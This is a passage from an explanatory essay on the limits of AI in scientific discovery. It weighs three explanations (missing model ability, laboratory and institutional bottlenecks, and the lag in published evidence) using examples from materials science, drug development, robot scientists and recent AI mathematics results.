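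Their third concern is that different models produce similar ideas. When they asked 12 leading models from four providers to propose hypotheses in two sciences, the answers converged. This could reduce the chance of finding a correct hypothesis. If each hypothesis has an independent 10% chance of being right, 12 different ones have a 72% chance of including a correct one, whereas 12 versions of the same one still have only a 10% chance. However, the convergence does not prove that the models' answers were poor, because 12 good chemists might also have converged on the most plausible idea.

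A model can also predict accurately without capturing the cause. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, reproduce a test in which a transformer predicted the paths of planets very well, but the forces it had learned did not match Newton's law. Such a model could fail on an unfamiliar solar system. Similarly, a medical model might predict which patients recover but not what would happen if doctors changed the treatment.

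### Limits that a better model would not remove

Channing and Ghosh think social and institutional problems often limit AI's contribution to science more than technical ones do. Laboratories store data in incompatible formats, universities give little credit for building a good dataset, and many scientists and machine-learning researchers cannot judge each other's work. As a positive example, they cite the protein-folding contest that AlphaFold won, where a whole field had agreed on a problem and a fair way to measure progress.

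Figures for new materials show how a bottleneck can move from predicting materials to making them. GNoME, a specialised Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. Outside researchers had made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000. Nobody needs most of the rest, so the low share doesn't mean GNoME failed, but predicting more structures would hardly help a laboratory whose furnaces are already full.

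Channing and Ghosh report that Insilico Medicine developed an AI-designed drug in under 18 months at about a tenth of the usual cost, and that the drug had positive results in phase 2 clinical trials. The savings came from the work before the trials, which still had to be carried out.

Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed. The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes, used logic to represent rival hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran them and updated the probabilities. If one of eight equally likely genes is responsible for a reaction, and a yes-or-no experiment can test any group of them, testing one gene at a time may take seven experiments. Testing half the remaining genes each time always takes three, and no plan can do better on average.

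More knowledge can still help. A model with enough information about yeast to assign a 93% probability to one gene and 1% to each of the others could test that gene first, and would need only about 1.2 experiments on average. That information usually comes from earlier experiments, so a better scientist, human or artificial, reduces laboratory work by using old evidence well, and the reduction is largest where plenty of old evidence exists.

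King is more optimistic than the other authors. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) he argues that machines can already automate the individual components of science, and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. He thinks progress toward AI that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule. But he agrees with Bisht and colleagues that people are still better at recognising important questions and at the parts of experimental work that are not written down. If those count as components of science, machines cannot yet automate every component.

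Bottlenecks also exist in ordinary office work. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time between an idea for a program and its release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If AI triples the speed of coding, the total time falls by 20%, so a team can release 25% more programs. Someone who counted lines of code would report a threefold increase. Any study of AI at work therefore has to measure the finished product, and even a very capable model may produce only a modest gain.

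People also have to step in when a model goes wrong, as they often did in OpenAI's tests of its "research intern". The cause could be a missing ability or a weakness that the next model will not have.

### How quickly the evidence ages

The third explanation is that by the time researchers design, run and publish a study, the developer has already replaced the model they tested. The best evidence comes from mathematics. In October 2025, GPT-5's supposed solutions to Erdős problems came from literature searches. Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, in which AI systems tried to prove results that the organisers had proved but not published. Scientific American described the outcome as lukewarm, and experts quickly questioned several solutions that had looked credible.

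In the second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing their source. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. By the end of October, a quarter of Bloom's hardest Erdős problems had been solved. The conditions changed each time, so these results do not form a trend, but any conclusion in late 2025 that general models could not do original mathematics was out of date within a year.

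Part of the lag is outside researchers' control. OpenAI's October results came from a model it had not released, and it gave no release date. A laboratory could read the proofs but not use the model to research the disease it studies.

The same might happen in the natural sciences. In a study by Ríos-García and others, the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success at scientific tasks, and the software around it for only 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues cite this result to show that better software will not be enough. It also suggests that a better model would help a good deal, as the lag explanation predicts.

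Progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to how quickly general models will produce results in experimental sciences. Because a program can check proofs, developers can use them to train models by reinforcement learning as many times as their computing budget allows. Experiments that take months provide far less feedback for training. Bisht and colleagues propose using scientific simulations to provide that feedback, which would help where the simulation is accurate but could train a model to repeat the simulation's errors where it is not.

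### An experiment to separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different things, so a patient funder could test them. The funder would take a large set of battery projects that AI systems run with an older model, measure how many produce a material that works in a real cell, and then change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | A newer model replaces the older one | Laboratory capacity triples | Experienced scientists join the newer model |
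|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain |
| Bottlenecks | Small gain | Large gain | Small gain |
| Lag | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |

A capable model in a poorly equipped laboratory may need both better advice and more equipment, so more than one change could bring a large gain. The scientists would have to contribute only their judgement about which problems to pursue and which recipes to distrust. If they also brought their own instruments, the last column would reflect capacity as well as judgement.

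The main difficulty with a trial is its cost. If 10% of projects succeed with the older model and 20% with the newer one, a trial would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The trial could use fewer projects if it measured a more common outcome than a finished battery, such as whether a material conducts as well as predicted, but it might then miss later bottlenecks.

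A single laboratory can run a smaller test by keeping the data and instructions from every project in which an AI system failed and giving them to each new model. It would have to exclude questions that had been answered in print before the new model's training ended, as Epoch AI plans to do with the Erdős problems. If the new model finds a material that passes the same tests, the earlier system probably failed because models were not yet capable enough. If the new model proposes sensible experiments that then wait six months for a furnace, the laboratory is short of equipment and should buy a furnace.
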